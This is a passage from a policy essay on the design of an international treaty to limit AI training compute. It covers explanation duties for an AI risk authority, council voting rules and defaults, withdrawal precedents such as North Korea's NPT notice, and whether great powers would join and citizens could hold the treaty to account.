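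The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. Scher and colleagues want only a few states to have a say in changing the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

The agreement's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and the limit on computation is a means to that end. The governments on the Council would control both the target and the instrument, so the technical body would be less independent than the Bank of England. That is easier for governments to accept, but two rivals would have to agree on a technical judgement every time the limit needed to change.

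The threshold would need to change often. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that training methods improve, so a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP becomes more capable each year. The technical body could enforce the limit perfectly while the danger grew. The miss would result from the wrong target, which only the Council could change.

Scher and colleagues concentrate on how states would catch one another cheating. Their outline of the agreement does not specify what vote would reverse a decision by the technical body, or what that body would have to explain if it missed a secret project. The voting rule hardly matters while the Council has two members, because a simple majority and unanimity both require two votes. The outcome depends instead on what happens to the technical body's decision when the two members disagree. Suppose the technical body refuses to approve an American training run, the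 United States wants to reverse the refusal, and China disagrees. If the refusal stands unless the Council reverses it, China gets its way, but if the refusal lapses unless the Council confirms it, the United States does.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a looser arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, borrowing from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. An international organisation would certify countries whose own regulators met shared minimum standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. The organisation would have no power over companies. It would rely on national customs officers to enforce its decisions, so any government could in effect overrule it by letting the goods through, much as Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets states take their own health measures if they give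 reasons.

### Who should receive the explanation

The rest of this design extrapolates from the precedents. Suppose that 40 states have joined a treaty, elected a council of 15 and created an AI risk authority that can order any training run in their territory to stop. If the authority fails to prevent a serious incident, it has to write an open letter, as a national authority would, but it is less obvious who should receive the letter when the authority answers to many states.

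The letter should go to both the council and the national parliaments. The authority would send it to the council and publish it the same day. Each government would then have 10 days to lay it before its own parliament, with a reply stating whether the government agreed and how its delegate had voted on any related order. If only the council received the letter, governments that shared the blame could agree to suppress it. Sending it only to parliaments would leave the authority's head answering to 40 of them, some with little freedom to ask questions.

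The replies could be more useful than the British Chancellor's, because 40 governments will not all have the same reason to stay quiet. A state that had warned about the danger would want its warning known. The authority's head could also appear every quarter before a joint committee of legislators from the member states, much as the European Central Bank's president does before the European Parliament.

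Secret evidence makes the letter harder to write. Intelligence agencies would find many of the hidden data centres, and if the authority revealed how, the agencies might lose their sources. But governments make mistakes with secret evidence that nobody else can check. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong.

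A reasonable compromise would be to tell the accused state the place and dates of the suspected training run, so that it can answer the charge, without naming the source. A small group of cleared inspectors from several countries would see the rest. One government's intelligence could justify an inspection or a short halt, but the authority would need evidence of its own before imposing a longer halt.

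Even an inspection may leave doubt about whether a hidden training run exists. Suppose a tip about one has a 70% chance of being right, and inspectors find a run 80% of the time when it exists and wrongly report one 5% of the time when it doesn't. If they report a run, the chance that it exists rises to about 97%, but if they find nothing, it falls only to about 33%. The authority's letter should state such a figure, because "we found nothing" would sound as if inspectors had ruled out a run.

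The letter must also separate the authority's failures from breaches by a party. The table shows how this might work in five invented cases.

| What happened | Who was at fault | Who should explain |
|---|---|---|
| A state hid a data centre, and inspectors missed it despite following a sound plan | The state | The state, with a note from the authority on what it had checked |
| A state declared a training run honestly, the authority approved it, and the system proved dangerous | The authority, if it misjudged the evidence | The authority |
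| A state refused entry to inspectors, and the authority told nobody for two months | Both | Both, separately |
| A state refused entry, the authority reported this at once, and the council did nothing | The state and the council | The state, and each council member |
| Everyone obeyed the limit, but better training methods made it too loose | The council, if the authority had warned it | The council |

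In the last two cases, the governments overseeing the authority failed to do their job, even though the authority did its own. If only the authority had to write a letter, the governments' failure would be hidden, so the council needs a duty to explain too. The authority and the accused state would each have a motive to blame the other, so someone else should settle the facts. The council could appoint a reviewer, with the accused state excluded from the vote.

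### Votes needed to stop an order

Suppose the authority orders an American company to halt a training run for 30 days. The council's 15 members are the United States and four allies, China and three partners, and six states in neither group. The number of votes needed to uphold or overturn the order depends on the majority the treaty requires. A three-quarters majority requires 12 votes, because three-quarters of 15 is 11.25.

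| Votes required to pass a motion | Votes against, or absences, that defeat it | US and 4 allies (5 votes) | China and 3 partners (4 votes) | US and China alone (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority: 8 | 8 | Need 3 more | Need 4 more | Need 6 more |
| Three-quarters: 12 | 4 | Can block | Can block | Need 2 more |
| Unanimity: 15 | 1 | Can block | Can block | Either can block |

The effect of a block depends on the default. If the order stands unless the council votes to stop it, a blocking group keeps it in force. Under simple majority, the United States and its allies could stop the order with the votes of three of the six unaligned states. Under the three-quarters rule, even all six would bring them to only 11 votes, so they would also need China or one of its partners. Under unanimity, China alone could keep the order in force.

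If the order lapses without council approval, any group with enough votes to block approval can end it. The United States could do this by itself under unanimity, and with only its allies under the three-quarters rule. Under simple majority, the United States and its allies would again need three of the unaligned states, but those states would only have to stay away.

The default matters most when the council is closely divided. Suppose eight members support the order and seven oppose it. If orders stand by default, the order survives under all three rules. If they lapse by default, it survives only under simple majority, and only if all eight supporters attend.

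Barring the accused state from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would make little difference here. If approval still required 12 votes and the United States could not vote, its four allies could block the order by not attending.

Letting orders stand by default protects better against a dangerous system, but a rival could exploit that default. China would gain if an American company lost time, so China and its partners might keep a mistaken order in force after everyone else had seen the mistake. The United States could do the same to a Chinese company. A sunset would limit the damage. An order would stand for the first 30 days unless 12 members voted to stop it, then lapse unless eight voted to renew it. The United States and its allies could then end a mistaken order after a month with the support of three unaligned members, even if China objected. An order that let a risky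 system restart should need prior approval, as it would under a national authority.

Equal votes also fit badly with the distribution of computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's figures, which show that the United States has about 75% of the total capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Together, the two countries would have 2 of the 15 votes. But if votes followed computing power, the United States alone would have a simple majority and roughly the three-quarters needed under the stricter rule. China could not block anything and would have no reason to join.

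The United States can block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions without a formal veto, because they require 85% of the votes and it holds about a sixth. An AI treaty could similarly give both powers extra votes. Whether they used these to protect orders or block them would again depend on whether orders stood unless the parties overturned them or needed the parties' approval to take effect.

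### Leaving as an override

A state that loses a vote can still leave the treaty. Withdrawal is in effect an override that each party can use without the others' consent.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, and it has a duty to explain what the events were. But it judges for itself whether they justify leaving, and the withdrawal has no time limit.

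North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors demanded to see two suspicious sites. The notice period left time for talks with the United States, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties never agreed on whether this was valid. The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

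The notice period helped in 1993 because the other side used it to negotiate. In 2003 North Korea reduced it to a day. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring the full period to start again whenever a state suspends its notice. Slow enforcement is a harder problem, as other states took more than three years to impose serious penalties.

The parties to an AI treaty would have less time to respond to a withdrawal. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months. If a state left and resumed development at that pace, its systems could handle tasks about three to eight times as long after a year. The other parties should agree in advance what they will do when a state gives notice. For example, they could stop selling it chips and keep inspectors at its data centres until the withdrawal takes effect.

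Such penalties would do less to deter a great power. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left the following June without facing any sanctions. A rival's reaction might be a stronger deterrent. If the United States left an AI treaty to train larger systems, China would be free to do the same. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American company was only about six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, so the advantage might not last.

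The possibility of withdrawal also limits how much the authority can demand. Suppose leaving the treaty would harm a state as much as halting work for 90 days. The state would probably accept a 30-day order and perhaps one renewal, but would have little reason to accept a six-month halt, however the council voted. Making withdrawal more damaging would increase what the authority can demand more than any change in the voting rule would.

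### Would great powers accept it?

The obvious objection is that the United States would never join. It voted against a UN panel that cannot even recommend policies. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the risks of AI needed careful management, but that his government would not allow regulation that stifled the technology (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

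China sounds more willing. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a country that is behind risks little by asking for cooperation, since a limit would hold back the leader more. Xi has not had to say whether he would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

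The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which both powers accepted intrusive inspections, is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. Neither country needed chemical weapons by the time it joined, whereas both expect AI to bring them wealth and military power.

A more promising reply is that the powers might join a body that could not overrule them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted its authority in 1945 because each of them can veto its decisions. An AI treaty could likewise let the United States and China each cancel an order against its own companies, on condition that it published its reasons. This condition has a precedent too. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to hold a debate within 10 working days of any veto by a permanent member. The debates have not stopped the vetoes, and a state with a veto could still let a dangerous training run continue,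 but other governments would know about the run and could prepare.

States could also begin without the two powers. They would directly control only about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's sample, but some of them can influence the supply of chips. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership on chip supply in June 2026, and would probably hesitate to use this leverage against the United States.

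For now, the objection is right about binding orders, but it is weaker against a shared explanation duty. The United States and China went from a dialogue that only one of them had announced to an agreed incident channel in about four months. They could add a published trigger and a deadline for written reasons without giving anyone power over their companies.

### Could citizens hold it to account?

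The other serious objection is that the treaty would weaken democratic control. British voters who dislike the Bank of England's inflation target can vote for a party that promises to change it. Under the treaty, they could at most change one of 40 governments, 25 of which would have no seat on the council. Governments could also avoid blame for an unpopular halt by telling voters that the council had decided it, much as Donald Fleming disclaimed responsibility for the Bank of Canada.

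Published votes would make this harder, because each government would have to defend its delegate's vote. Parliamentary committees could also instruct their countries' delegates on the AI council before a vote, much as Denmark's ministers need a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate important decisions in the EU's council of ministers. These committees would have to act quickly or give standing instructions for emergencies, and the more tightly they bound their delegates, the harder it would be for the council to compromise. If orders took effect immediately and stood by default, parliaments would have some time to discuss them without leaving a dangerous system running.

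These measures would do little for citizens of states without free elections. Publishing a Chinese delegate's vote would inform people abroad, but Chinese citizens could not vote out the government that gave the delegate instructions.

The fairest comparison, though, is with what citizens can do now. Most people live in countries with no leading AI company, but an accident at an American or Chinese laboratory could still harm them. A voter in Kenya has no say over those laboratories and no right to an explanation from them. If Kenya joined the treaty, she could read the authority's letter and her government's reply, and her member of parliament could ask the minister about both.
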